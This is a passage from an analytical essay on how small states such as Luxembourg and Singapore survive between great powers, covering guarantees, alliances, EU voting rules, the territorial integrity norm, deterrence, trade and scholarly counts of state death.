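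The stronger guarantee did not keep Belgium out of the war either. Germany's leaders knew that Britain might fight and invaded anyway, because they hoped to beat France quickly. Germany occupied most of Belgium for four years, and in the first weeks its soldiers killed more than 5,000 Belgian civilians. Luxembourg, which could not resist, kept its own government under the occupation and suffered much less. A guarantor may therefore fight for a small state, and even win, without preventing its invasion.

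### Occupation and the end of neutrality

Grand Duchess Marie-Adélaïde stayed in Luxembourg during the First World War, and critics at home and among the Allies thought her too friendly to the Germans. After the war Belgium hoped to absorb Luxembourg, and she abdicated in 1919 in favour of her sister Charlotte.

In January 1940 the ministers secretly decided to leave if Germany occupied the whole country, according to Liberation Route's *Luxembourg government in exile*. Germany invaded on 10 May. The grand duchess and four ministers escaped through France and Portugal to Britain and Canada, where they worked to have Luxembourg recognised as an ally.

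That summer Germany put the country under Gustav Simon, the Nazi party chief of the neighbouring Koblenz-Trier region, and later annexed Luxembourg in all but name. Kolnberger notes that Luxembourg had vanished from the map once before, when France absorbed it from 1795 to 1814. Allied troops liberated it in September 1944. According to *1940-1945*, the exiles' choice of side won Luxembourg full international recognition straight after the war.

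The Luxembourg government's *Openness to the world* says the country gave up neutrality because neutrality had not protected it from two invasions. This is true, but no other protection available in 1940 would have done better. France had one of the largest armies in Europe and an alliance with Britain, and it fell within six weeks. The invasion of 1940 is evidence that a small state between great powers at war is in serious trouble whatever its legal status.

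Luxembourg introduced conscription in 1944 and removed neutrality from its constitution in 1948. That March it signed the Brussels Treaty with Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands, in which each member promised all the military help in its power to any member that was attacked. Luxembourg was a founding member of NATO in 1949. Chronicle.lu's *NATO turns 75* describes political support for joining as near-unanimous.

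Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty closes the loophole that Derby had relied on. Each ally must help an attacked member "individually and in concert", so it cannot refuse because another ally has. But each ally need only take the action it thinks necessary, so it keeps much of the discretion Derby claimed. The main reason to trust NATO more than the treaty of 1867 was that American, British and other troops were stationed in West Germany, between Luxembourg and the Soviet army, and would have been fighting from the start.

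### Votes and vetoes

Joseph Bech, Luxembourg's foreign minister for 33 years, signed the North Atlantic Treaty. According to a NATO profile, he thought only political and economic integration could guarantee peace in Europe. Luxembourg joined the European Coal and Steel Community in 1952 and co-founded the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, in 1958.

In the EEC's Council of Ministers, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A majority decision on a proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive, needed 12 of the 17 votes. Because the other five countries each had an even number of votes, their votes in favour always added up to either 12 or more, which was enough without Luxembourg, or 10 or fewer, which Luxembourg could raise to 11 at most. Luxembourg therefore could not change the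 result of such a vote.

The veto mattered far more, because many decisions needed unanimity. From 1966, the informal Luxembourg Compromise, named after the place where ministers reached it, also let a government hold out for consensus when it claimed that a very important interest was at stake. The EU now takes most decisions by a majority of at least 15 of its 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of its people. Luxembourg has about 0.15 per cent of the population, but its government counts as much as any other towards the 15. Taxation, most foreign policy and the admission of new members still require unanimity.

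Luxembourg relied on the EU's unanimity rule to protect its banks' secrecy. In 2013 it agreed to tell other EU governments automatically, from 2015, about interest that their residents earned in Luxembourg. By then the United States was demanding similar information from foreign banks, under a law that imposed a 30 per cent levy on payments from America to banks that did not comply. Luxembourg had used its veto to hold off larger EU members for more than a decade, but the veto gave it no defence against a strong state outside the EU.

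Luxembourg also had a vote in the German Confederation, where it sat with Austria and Prussia and could occasionally decide the outcome. It repeatedly failed to apply decisions it disliked, such as those on press censorship, and Kolnberger explains that the Confederation had no means of enforcing them. The EU, by contrast, can withhold money from governments, and its court can fine them. In 2024 the court ordered Hungary to pay 200 million euros, and a million more for each day of delay, for ignoring a judgment on asylum. These powers make membership more demanding for a small country, but they also mean that larger members face penalties for disregarding the rules.

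France and Germany haven't fought since 1945, and Luxembourg, which lies between them, has been safe. Kolnberger calls European integration Luxembourg's strongest source of security today. Integration lowered V again, since French and German firms can now invest, buy steel or open a bank in Luxembourg without anyone conquering it. But American troops, the common Soviet threat and Germany's defeat in 1945 also made war less likely, and we can't know whether they would have been enough without the EEC.

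### Why a hegemon might bind itself

The American political scientist John Ikenberry gives the best-known account of why a very strong state would accept rules that protect weak ones. His *After Victory* (2001) compares the settlements after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. A state that emerges from such a war far stronger than the others can dominate them, withdraw, or try to turn its advantage into an order that others will accept. Weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them. If it ties itself to institutions in which they have a say, they have less to fear and less reason to resist it or unite against it.

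The strong state gives up some freedom of action in return. It spends less on coercion, and the rules it wrote while it was strong may still serve it after its lead shrinks. Ikenberry thinks democracies can make this bargain more easily because outsiders can watch and lobby their governments, which makes their promises of restraint more believable. But a leader that did not need willing partners and did not expect anyone to catch up would have much less reason to bind itself.

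Realists doubt that institutions really bind strong states. John Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) argues that institutions mainly reflect the distribution of power, that the strongest states create them to keep or increase their share of it, and that they have little independent effect on what those states do. On this view, NATO kept the peace in Western Europe during the Cold War because it was an instrument of American power. Stephen Krasner's *Sovereignty* (1999) calls the rule against interfering in other states' internal affairs "organized hypocrisy", because rulers have professed it for centuries while breaking it whenever they had the strength and a good enough reason.

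The EU offers evidence for both sides. When France and Germany broke the limits on budget deficits in 2003, finance ministers suspended the procedure that could have led to fines, which is what Mearsheimer would expect. But both countries have let courts and majority votes overrule them on many matters for decades, because they value the EU as a whole more than winning any particular case.

Both theories can explain why a hegemon follows rules that suit it. They differ when following a rule would hurt the hegemon in one case but the order as a whole still benefits it. Ikenberry thinks the hegemon then has a reason to comply, and would expect it to be worse off later if it doesn't, because others would cooperate less. A realist expects it to break the rule and others to mostly put up with it, as long as they need its market or its army.

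### Has conquest declined?

The territorial integrity norm, the rule that borders may not be changed by force, is the part of the rules-based order that matters most to small states. Mark Zacher made the case for its strength in *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001). He listed wars between states over territory from 1648 to 2000 and checked whether land changed hands as a result. It did in about four out of five wars before 1945, but in only 12 out of 40, or 30 per cent, between 1946 and 2000. The last successful case of territorial expansion on his list was Morocco's absorption of Western Sahara in 1976.

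Zacher traces the norm to the League of Nations after 1918, its general acceptance to the UN Charter of 1945, and its consolidation to the mid-1970s. He attributes it partly to practical interests, because governments had come to fear that territorial wars would spread and newly independent states with weak armies and disputed borders wanted protection. He also attributes it to a growing belief among Western democracies that taking another people's land was wrong. The effects of these changes are hard to separate from those of nuclear weapons and American predominance, which appeared at about the same time and might have reduced conquest on their own.

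Zacher's list also misses any seizure that the victim did not fight over, because it counts only wars. Dan Altman filled this gap in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945 and the Limits of the Territorial Integrity Norm* (2020) by collecting attempts at conquest whether or not they led to war. He found that attempts to take whole countries became very rare, but attempts to take parts of countries remained much more common than earlier scholars had thought.

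Before 1945 a conqueror often started a war and then occupied a large area. More recently, states have tended to seize a small area quickly and gamble that the victim will not go to war over it. They increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison. Altman concludes that states are much more restrained about starting wars than about taking land. In an earlier article, from 2017, he counted 112 such seizures between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which a state got another to hand over land by publicly threatening it.

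Altman's finding is consistent with Zacher's figures, because Zacher counted wars, which leaves out seizures that provoked none. But it changes what a small state should expect from the norm. If Zacher is right, governments think conquest is illegitimate and should be reluctant to attempt even an easy one. If Altman is right, a small state needs to convince an attacker that a seizure would start a war. Luxembourg is so small that the whole country may count as the kind of small territory an attacker would expect to seize without one.

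### Ukraine, Venezuela and Greenland

Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 resembled the method Altman describes. Soldiers without insignia took the peninsula within weeks and almost without fighting, although two million people lived there and Ukraine had bases there. The UN General Assembly rejected the annexation by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. Western governments suspended Russia from the G8 group of leading economies and imposed fairly mild sanctions.

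Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 fit neither Altman's pattern nor Zacher's, because it was a huge war to take large and populous regions. This time 141 states voted to condemn the invasion and 5 voted against. Western governments froze around 300 billion dollars of Russia's central-bank reserves, and Finland and Sweden joined NATO. Russia's heaviest losses came from Ukrainian soldiers, many of them using donated weapons. So the norm mattered mainly because it led other countries to arm Ukraine. Those weapons helped only because Ukraine was willing and able to fight. At the start of 2026 Russia still held about a fifth of the country.

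American policy had changed by then. In February 2025 the United States voted with Russia against a General Assembly resolution condemning the invasion, as Daljit Singh notes in Fulcrum's *The Rules-based Order*, a commentary from a Singapore research institute. The resolution passed with 93 votes, far fewer than in 2022. Washington also at first demanded $500 billion in mineral rights from Ukraine as repayment for military aid, which was hard to reconcile with the Budapest Memorandum's promise to refrain from economic coercion.

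On 3 January 2026 American forces struck Caracas, captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. The UN Secretary-General condemned the operation as a violation of the Charter, according to Sophie Wushuang Yi in Fulcrum's *Questioning the Question* (2026). Maduro's vice-president took over and no border moved, so in Zacher's terms the operation did not violate the territorial integrity norm. The United States had broken the rule against intervention, which Krasner thinks strong states have always broken. Grey drew the same distinction in 1914, when he told the Commons that small states feared for their independence more than for their territory. Germany had offered to leave Belgium's borders intact after the war, but he did not think that was enough.

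The US action in Venezuela has a close precedent. In 1989 the United States invaded Panama and arrested its ruler, Manuel Noriega, also on drug charges. The General Assembly and the Organization of American States condemned the invasion, and the rules-based order survived. In 2026 the United States again faced little beyond condemnation, and its veto prevented any action by the Security Council. Taken alone, Venezuela is therefore weak evidence that the order has recently collapsed, and better evidence that it never gave small states much protection against this kind of attack by a permanent member.

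Greenland is a more direct test of the territorial norm, because the United States wanted the territory itself. In January 2026 President Trump spoke of using military force, and several European countries sent troops to the island. He then threatened eight European states with tariffs. Later that month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he ruled out force, demanded immediate negotiations, and suspended the tariffs after announcing the "framework of a future deal" with NATO's secretary-general.

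Lord Houghton's objection of 1867 applies almost unchanged to Greenland, since the likely aggressor was one of the guarantors. Nobody expected NATO to fight the United States for Denmark. Greenland also has fewer than 60,000 people and almost no defenders, features that Altman associates with seizure. The European troops could not have held the island, but they would have made it harder for the United States to take it without shooting at allies. The EU sets trade policy for all its members, so the United States could not have a tariff dispute with Denmark alone.

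The retreat has possible explanations other than the norm. Yields on American government bonds swung and the dollar fell at the time of the threats, according to *The Silent Majority of the New South* (2026), a brief from the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan research institute. Trump may also have been threatening force to bargain. Open threats rarely win land, if Altman's count of 13 cases is any guide. Greenland was still Danish when Icelanders voted in August, though the dispute was not over.

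By July 2026 the United States had also gone to war with Iran. Stephanie Chew, a Singapore lawyer, argued that month in TSMP's *New World Disorder* (2026) that a norm applied only to one's adversaries is a weapon. Governments that punish Russia and excuse the United States weaken the rule they are defending, even though Russia had annexed parts of Ukraine and the United States had taken no territory from Venezuela or Denmark.

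If Ikenberry is right, the United States will lose cooperation, and there are some signs of this. Canada sends 70 to 75 per cent of its exports to the United States, and its prime minister, Mark Carney, said in January that he wanted to bring that below 50 per cent in the long run. The EU has concluded a trade agreement with four South American countries after 26 years of talks, and the Policy Center says Trump's tariffs helped bring it about. These losses are real but slow, and a president may leave office before his country feels most of them.

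The Policy Center adds that small states are much less able to inflict such losses. Canada and France have large markets and many diplomats, so the United States loses something when they turn elsewhere. It gives the examples of Jordan and Lebanon, which depend on the same rules but whose departure would do a great power very little harm.

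## Being useful and hard to take: Singapore

Singapore has about as many people as Lebanon, but larger states would lose much more if they could no longer trade with Singapore or use its port than if they lost access to Lebanon. Its governments deliberately built up that position. They have also spent heavily on an army, so that anyone who seized the island would suffer losses.

When a stronger state considers seizing Singapore, Singapore's army raises C, the cost of conquest, and its trade raises T, what the conqueror would lose by ending a profitable relationship. T is high when a country's customers can already buy what they want from it and would get less by owning it. A small state can do a good deal to raise C and T by itself, whereas protection from a patron or a treaty depends on somebody else's promise. Singapore's leaders chose to rely on an army and trade partly because a patron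 had already failed them.

### The British base and its fall

Singapore was a British colony, and in 1938 Britain opened a large naval base on the island's north coast to defend its Asian empire against Japan. Britain could not afford one fleet for Europe and another for Asia, so it planned to send warships from home in a crisis. The garrison had to hold out until they arrived. During 1939 British planners lengthened the expected wait from 70 days to 180.

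When Japan attacked in December 1941, Britain was already fighting Germany and Italy. Britain had sent two large warships, but Japanese aircraft sank both within days. Japanese troops advanced down the Malay peninsula, crossed the strait to Singapore on 8 February 1942 and captured it in a week. About 80,000 British, Indian and Australian soldiers surrendered to a smaller force. The Japanese army then rounded up and killed Chinese men it suspected of hostility. Estimates of the dead run from 5,000 to 50,000.

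Unlike the guarantors of Luxembourg in 1914, Britain was bound by its own interests as well as its word. It had spent years and a great deal of money preparing to defend Singapore, but it failed because it needed its ships elsewhere. A small state therefore has to consider whether its patron will be able to help, as well as whether it will want to.

The base also gave Japan a stronger reason to attack Singapore. Japan wanted the oil of the Dutch East Indies, and a British fleet at Singapore could have cut the route to it. So a place that is very useful to one great power can become a target for that power's rival, as Iceland nearly did in 1940.

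### The poisonous shrimp

Britain returned in 1945 and gave Singapore self-government in 1959. Singapore joined the new federation of Malaysia in 1963, and Malaysia expelled it on 9 August 1965 after quarrels over race, money and party politics. The prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, had wanted Singapore to stay. His new country had two infantry battalions and depended on Malaysia for much of its water. Indonesia was waging a campaign of sabotage against Malaysia, and a bomb planted by its marines had killed three people in Singapore that March.

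British forces were still in Singapore, and their bases brought in about a fifth of the island's income. In January 1968 Britain announced it would withdraw them by the end of 1971. Singapore had begun conscripting young men in 1967, with Israeli officers advising its new army. The five-power arrangement that followed the British withdrawal commits Britain, Australia and New Zealand only to consult if someone attacks Singapore or Malaysia.

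In 1966 Lee explained the thinking to students with a Chinese proverb in which big fish eat small fish and small fish eat shrimps. *LKY's 1966 poisonous shrimp analogy* (2022), in the ruling party's magazine Petir, reports that he said some shrimps survive because they are poisonous and give "digestive upsets" to fish that eat them. Mothership's *S'pore must be a 'poisonous shrimp' to survive* (2018) takes the speech to mean that diplomacy is necessary but can't protect a small country without a credible army.

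Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, because the defender threatens to make victory painful. In deterrence by denial, the defender threatens to stop the attack from succeeding. Punishment is cheaper, but a poisonous shrimp still dies when a fish eats it. Singapore is about 50 kilometres long and mostly city, so its army has nowhere to retreat and its people would be in the middle of any battle. As the country grew richer, its planners therefore moved towards denial, buying aircraft, submarines and armour to meet an attacker beyond the island.

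The army's contribution to Singapore's security is hard to measure. Nobody has attacked Singapore since 1965, but the most dangerous threat it faced ended for other reasons. Indonesia's President Sukarno lost power to General Suharto, who ended the campaign against Malaysia in 1966, before Singapore had much of an army. In 1967 Indonesia founded ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, with Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines. The army probably did more to discourage threats in later disputes with Malaysia over water. It would be less useful against a great power, which could blockade the island without landing troops.

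Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, told parliament in February 2026 that Singapore had spent between 3 and 6 per cent of its output on defence for six decades (*Speeches by MFA Political Office Holders during the Committee Of Supply Debate*, 2026). He also said that Singapore had never expected anyone else to defend it. That seems inconsistent with its first six years of independence, when British troops defended it.

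### A port and bank for everyone

Singapore turned the naval dockyard into a commercial shipyard and courted foreign manufacturers at a time when many newly independent countries distrusted them. Its port, on the main sea route between the Indian and Pacific oceans, now handles more containers than any other port except Shanghai. By Balakrishnan's figures, output per head rose from 500 US dollars in 1965 to over 90,000. Prices in the United States have risen about tenfold since then, so the real increase is roughly eighteenfold.

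Singapore tries to be valuable to several great powers at once. American firms have invested more there than firms from the next four countries combined, and China has been its largest goods trading partner for most of the past decade. Singapore gave American forces access to its facilities in the 1990s, after the United States lost its bases in the Philippines. In IPS Commons' *Agency, Activism and Arm-Twisting in Singapore's Foreign Policy Directions*, Shashi Jayakumar, a Singaporean security consultant, lists some of Singapore's overlapping memberships. It signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on the supply chain for AI, in December 2025, and it belongs to a group supporting China's Global Development Initiative.

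These ties let Singapore refuse some of a great power's demands. If China stops buying, Singapore can sell more to others, and the United States would risk pushing a useful port towards its rival by demanding that Singapore cut its ties with China. Balakrishnan calls this being useful without being "made use of".

Singapore has still faced consequences for refusing larger states. In 1968 it hanged the two Indonesian marines who had planted the 1965 bomb, despite a plea from Suharto, and a mob in Jakarta sacked Singapore's embassy. In 1975 it was the only ASEAN member that did not vote against a United Nations resolution deploring Indonesia's intervention in East Timor. Jayakumar writes that Indonesia boycotted Singapore's National Day receptions and delayed joint exercises. By 1977 Singapore had decided not to oppose the annexation actively, though it still did not recognise it in law. In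 2016 Hong Kong seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from training in Taiwan, which China claims, and held them for two months.

Lee thought Singapore's usefulness was fragile. Balakrishnan quoted him as saying that small countries perform "no vital or irreplaceable functions". Singapore's port is an example. In 2000 Maersk, the largest container line, moved its regional hub from Singapore to a new Malaysian port just across the strait. T is only what the customer would lose by switching to the next-best supplier, so if customers can move like this, T is small even when trade is large.

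Singapore's better defence is that it offers things a conqueror would find hard to copy, such as courts that enforce contracts between foreigners and a government that Americans and Chinese both trust to some extent. If the United States or China annexed Singapore, the new rulers could keep the port's cranes, but half of Singapore's customers would no longer trust it.

### How open markets remove the penalty of smallness

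A small home market ought to make a country poor, since its firms can't produce in large volumes and few taxpayers share the cost of government. In *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore explained that countries don't keep merging because a larger country, while sharing its fixed costs among more people, also contains more people who disagree about what the government should do. They later added trade to the analysis with Romain Wacziarg.

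A simplified version shows how trade changes the balance. Let s be one country's share of the world's people. Disagreement costs each person h × s, which grows with size, and government costs each person k ÷ s, which shrinks with size. If nobody can trade across borders, a bigger country also has a bigger market, worth b × s to each person. If borders are open to a degree w, from 0 for closed to 1 for fully open, people everywhere can reach much of the world market anyway, and the advantage of size falls to b × (1 − w) × s. The size that costs each person least is

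s = √(k ÷ (h − b(1 − w)))

With invented values of 4 for h, 1 for k and 3 for b, closed borders give s = √(1 ÷ 1) = 1, a single country for the whole world. Fully open borders give s = √(1 ÷ 4) = 0.5, so two countries would do better than one. Small countries become viable as markets open, but if markets close, they become poorer and have a reason to join larger ones. Alesina and Spolaore apply similar reasoning to defence. A big country can share the cost of an army among more people, but this advantage matters less in a more peaceful world.

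In *Small States, Small Problems?* (2000), William Easterly and Aart Kraay, then at the World Bank, tested whether small countries are at a disadvantage. They collected data on 157 countries from 1960 to 1995 and counted 33 as small because their average population was under a million, including Iceland and Luxembourg but not Singapore. They compared these with larger countries, allowing for differences between continents and for whether a country exported oil or belonged to the OECD, the club of rich economies.

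Small states were about 50 per cent richer per head than larger ones in similar circumstances. The advantage was still nearly 40 per cent without Bermuda and the Bahamas, two especially rich small states. Roughly two-thirds of the advantage came from higher productivity, although one would expect lower productivity if small scale were a serious handicap. Life expectancy was also about four years higher in small states.

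Small states grew about as fast as large ones, but less steadily. The standard deviation of their yearly growth was 1.4 percentage points higher. Their trade was also larger relative to output, by 54 percentage points. Easterly and Kraay estimated that the extra trade added about 0.65 percentage points a year to growth and the extra instability took away about 0.25, so openness raised growth on balance.

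These results concern prosperity, so one should be careful about drawing conclusions from them about security. The data exclude small states that larger neighbours absorbed before 1960. Two of the 33 are not states, since Bermuda is a British territory and Réunion is part of France.

Byron Blake made a more damaging objection at a conference in St Lucia. In *Comments on 'Small States'*, he argued that small states had done well because richer countries treated them specially. Caribbean banana growers had guaranteed sales in Europe, many governments received grants or cheap loans, and the Cold War made some locations valuable, including Singapore's. By 1999 much of this was disappearing. Blake did not measure how much the special treatment had been worth, and Easterly and Kraay did not allow for it, so the performance they measured may be partly due to it.

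Later studies have mostly agreed that small size is no great handicap. A study by Andrew Rose found no clear pattern. The later *Country size, economic performance and volatility* (Alouini and Hubert, 2019) measured size by population, output and farmland in 163 countries from 1960 to 2007, and found that larger countries performed worse. But its data stop a year before Iceland's banks failed, and it too found that small economies were less stable.

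Averages also hide large differences among small states. Lino Briguglio, who reviewed this literature for the IMF's evaluation office in *Economic Growth of Small Developing States* (2022), found in his own research that exposed small states with good economic policies tended to do well, while badly managed ones were among the worst performers in the world. Large countries can perhaps survive more bad policy.

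### Adjusting at home

Peter Katzenstein's *Small States in World Markets* (1985) explains how seven small European countries, including Austria, Denmark and Switzerland, managed this exposure. They couldn't shape world markets, and they couldn't shut out foreign competition because they needed imports and other countries would retaliate. So they let industries change and compensated the people who lost out, through welfare payments, retraining and wage agreements. Employers, unions and parties bargained continuously over these policies, and were more willing to compromise because they saw their country as small and vulnerable. Katzenstein traces these habits to the Depression and war of the 1930s and 1940s.

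Singapore in some ways resembles the small states Katzenstein described. Since 1972 employers, unions and government have agreed yearly guidelines on wages, and the state houses most citizens. Its ministers often say that foreign policy begins at home, because a divided country is easier to pressure. But Katzenstein described bargains among groups that could refuse, whereas one party has governed Singapore since 1959 and the main union federation is allied to it. The feeling of vulnerability that encourages compromise can also help a government discourage opposition.

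Easterly and Kraay found no significant difference in ethnic diversity between small and large states, and Singapore has large Malay and Indian minorities. The ethnic uniformity sometimes attributed to small countries therefore probably doesn't explain this cohesion.

### Does conquering a modern economy pay?

Scholars disagree about how much of a rich country's wealth survives a conquest. Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) argues that a ruthless occupier can extract a great deal from an industrial society, because industrial workers need wages, and modern transport and communications help the occupier police them. His cases include Germany's occupation of western Europe, Japan's empire in Korea, Taiwan and Manchuria, and Soviet control of eastern Europe after 1945. Most people in occupied western Europe kept working, and at the peak France probably handed over more than a third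 of its output to Germany.

Stephen Brooks's *Producing Security* (2005) argues that profiting from conquest has become much harder. Multinational firms now spread the making of a product over many countries, so an invader captures only one stage of it and loses access to the rest. Foreign firms also avoid occupied territory. Advanced industries need ideas and initiative from their staff, which an occupier's police methods tend to destroy. Brooks thinks conquering the most advanced economies is seldom profitable, though conquering countries that depend on exporting raw materials may still be.

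Brooks's effects could matter so much because a fall in output can cause a proportionally larger fall in what an occupier can take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy produces 100 and needs 40 to feed its workers and maintain its plants. An occupier could take up to 60. If firms and skilled people leave and output falls to 50 while those needs stay at 40, the occupier can take only 10, a drop of five-sixths.

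Brooks seems right about most of Singapore's income. Its chip plants depend on foreign machines and software, and its banks and foreign workers could leave. Liberman's evidence comes from before production spread across borders in this way. But Japan invaded in 1942 for the island's position rather than its income, and Singapore still sits beside a strait that carries much of Asia's oil. Brooks's argument also depends on an occupier needing willing workers and foreign suppliers, and a country with highly automated industry of its own might need neither.

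### A landlord seeking rent

Singapore has recently had more to fear from the price of access to markets than from invasion. On 14 February 2025, Ng Eng Hen, then defence minister, told a meeting in Munich that the image of the United States in Asia had changed from liberator to disruptor to "a landlord seeking rent" (*Remarks By Minister For Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, 2025). In an interview the same day, he still expected Singapore to fare well, because of its security ties with the United States and because it buys more from Americans than it sells to them (Stars and Stripes, 2025).

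The United States imposed tariffs on Singapore anyway that April, despite a free trade agreement signed in 2003. In July 2026 it announced a new 12.5 per cent tariff on about a third of what Singapore makes and exports to America, according to Xinhua's *One-third of Singapore domestic exports* (2026). The official reason was that Singapore and 59 other economies had not properly banned imports made with forced labour.

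On 25 November 2026 the US Trade Representative proposed tariffs of up to 20 per cent on Singapore and 13 other economies, which it accused of producing too much. These would not be added to the 12.5 per cent tariff. The Straits Times' *Over $9 billion of S'pore goods affected by US tariffs* reports that the proposal would affect exports worth 9.4 billion Singapore dollars, a little over 1 per cent of the country's output. The average tariff on Singaporean goods would rise from 7.8 to 10.3 per cent.

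So the direct damage would be modest, but some of the complaints concern Singapore's domestic policies. The American report objects to its industrial plans and to its compulsory pension savings scheme, which it says holds down consumption. Singapore could reduce the rate to 10 per cent by reaching a trade deal, and Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister, has said any deal will involve trade-offs.

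The American trade surplus with Singapore reached 33 billion US dollars in 2025, and 6,600 American companies have offices there. Singapore's usefulness did not prevent American tariffs, probably because Singapore was never likely to withhold it. Singapore declined to retaliate in 2025, since a country that depends on trade hurts itself most by restricting trade. Seizing the island would end the partnership, but a tariff leaves most of it in place, so T does little to deter tariffs.

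Quah (2026), in *Small states are the best bet for keeping world at peace*, points out that although trade with China brought the United States large gains overall, it put some Americans out of work, and their anger fed protectionism. Leaders may therefore win votes by taxing a partner's goods even when their country gains from the trade.

### If markets close

Singapore's trade is more than three times its output, but much of it is goods that only pass through the port, so a fall in trade would reduce incomes less than proportionally. Higher tariffs in one large market are also far less severe than a general closure of markets. In 2025 Singapore's economy did better than the government expected, despite the tariffs. The country is also looking for other markets. That year it upgraded its partnerships with Australia, France, India, New Zealand and Vietnam, and it belongs to a new group of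 16 small and medium-sized economies that cooperate on investment and supply chains.

Balakrishnan argued in his February speech that a fractured world makes a trusted, stable hub more valuable, because people who distrust each other still need somewhere to do business. Being such a hub worked well for Switzerland during the Cold War, but it stops working if each side demands that the hub exclude the other. Balakrishnan (2025) had warned parliament that others might criticise Singapore for hosting companies from both sides. The November 2026 report did so, listing openness to Chinese investment and imports among Singapore's faults.

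A general closure would also weaken Singapore's army, because trade pays for it. If output halved and Singapore kept spending 3 per cent of it on defence, the defence budget would halve too. The same shock could therefore reduce both C and T, even though they look like separate protections.

### If only one great power matters

In February 2026 Balakrishnan ruled out sheltering under one dominant power, which he said would make Singapore a vassal state. He argued that a balance among great powers gives small states more room to manoeuvre than domination by one. He said Singapore had criticised both Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the American operation in Venezuela, and that the country would lose its independence if it ever lost the ability to say no.

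A January commentary from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) similarly argues that the United States could act in Venezuela at little risk because no other power challenges it in the Americas, whereas in Asia, China, India, Japan and Russia have overlapping interests and constrain one another. Iceland's leverage in the Cod Wars also came from rivalry between larger powers, since closing the American base would have helped the Soviet Union.

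Singapore also has to worry that the great powers might agree with each other. In *Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Interview* (2026), Balakrishnan says Singapore must be ready for a "condominium", or joint rule, as well as for conflict. If the United States and China divided Asia between them, neither would need to compete for Singapore's goodwill. Chan Heng Chee, a Singaporean ambassador, is less worried. In *Small States Likewise Possess Autonomy and Agency* (2026), she says the two already form a "G2" in practice, but that stable relations between them can give other countries more room. Both could be right, since a small state gains when its larger partners avoid war but loses when they stop competing.

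If there were a single dominant power, no rival would impose losses on it for mistreating Singapore, and it could set the terms of access to its market. It might still prefer a prosperous partner to an occupied city, as Brooks would predict, but it could demand nearly anything short of occupation. Singapore's army would still help to deter Malaysia or Indonesia. But Singapore's fighter aircraft are American, so if the dominant power were the United States, Singapore would need American permission to keep them flying for long.

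## Why some small states disappeared

Most of the small states that existed in Europe in 1700 are gone. Luxembourg, Singapore and Iceland survived, but studying only the survivors can't show which protections work. Suppose 100 small states had a patron, 100 had none, and 20 in each group survived. Someone who looked only at the survivors could find 20 with patrons and conclude that patrons help small states survive, even though just as many survived without one.

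### Counting small states since 1648

Matthias Maass has tried to count every small state since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. Kolnberger reports that Maass's count for Europe rose to as many as 427, alongside 19 large states. By 1813, after the French Revolution and Napoleon's conquests, it had dropped to 77. Maass's later figures, which cover the whole world, are 50 small states in 1945 and 106 in 1973.

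Kolnberger doubts that these small states are all the same sort of thing. A principality in 1700 was more like a family estate than a modern country. A ruler could gain one by marriage or lose one in an inheritance dispute. Kolnberger says that usually the dynasty vanished and its lands carried on under somebody else.

The totals also depend heavily on how the Holy Roman Empire, the loose union of mostly German lands that lasted until 1806, is counted. *War Did Make States*, a study of early modern Europe, compares two sets of historical maps. For central Europe in 1600, one shows 206 states and the other 25, although both define a state by who actually controlled the territory. The second set mostly treats the Empire as a single unit. Counted that way, far fewer states disappeared around 1800.

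A rising count is also poor evidence that small states have become safer, because it reflects both the states created and the states lost. The count roughly doubled after 1945, mainly because European empires broke up into new countries, and it would have done so even if a few older small states had disappeared.

### Does the international system decide?

In *Small states in world politics*, Maass (2017) thinks the fate of small states depends mostly on how the great powers deal with one another. The book divides the history since 1648 into three periods. Until 1814 the great powers balanced against each other, from 1815 to 1918 they managed Europe together, and since then they have set up organisations that are supposed to protect every state.

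The chapter *Power politics and small state survival* explains that small states once survived as a side effect of rivalry among kings. A king who seized a few principalities could expect other kings to object, because they did not want him to grow stronger. In the nineteenth century the great powers worried less about one another's gains in Germany and Italy, at least at the decisive moments, and new national states absorbed many of the remaining small ones. Prussia annexed Hanover, Nassau, Frankfurt and part of Hesse in 1866, and no great power intervened on their behalf.

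In the NOVAsia interview *The strong do what they can and the weak suffer*, Maass said that other states could once legally absorb a failed state, whereas today they try to help it recover. The rule is now "once you exist you exist". *Sovereignty at the Extremes* (2016), a study of the very smallest states, similarly describes today's system as permissive.

This explanation is weakest for the third period. Collective security began with the League of Nations in 1919, and within about twenty years Ethiopia, Austria, Czechoslovakia, Albania and the three Baltic states had all lost their independence. Maass can reply that the League and the United Nations were different systems, but they differed mostly in whether strong states were willing to enforce the rules. That leaves open why strong states were willing after 1945 and not before.

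### How often states died

*State Death in the International System*, by the political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2004), studies state deaths since 1816, so it leaves out the German losses under Napoleon. Fazal says a state dies when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. This makes the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq violent state deaths, even though the borders did not move. Somalia's collapse in 1991 would not count, because no other state took over, though Lemke's *How States Die* uses a broader definition that includes it. A country that obeys a stronger neighbour but remains formally independent has not died by Fazal's definition, so her figures leave out most coercion.

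Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of student notes on Fazal's article, lists 50 deaths among 202 states between 1816 and 2003, most of them violent. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, writes that about a quarter of all states died violently between 1816 and 1945, when one disappeared every three years on average. According to the publisher's summary of her book *State Death*, half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist. The fractions differ partly because the 202 states include dozens formed after 1945, which have existed only in the safer period.

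There were roughly 65 states then, about a third as many as now. With one dying every three years, each had about a 1 in 195 chance of dying in a given year, or 23 per cent over fifty years. At the same rate, today's 195 or so countries would lose one every year.

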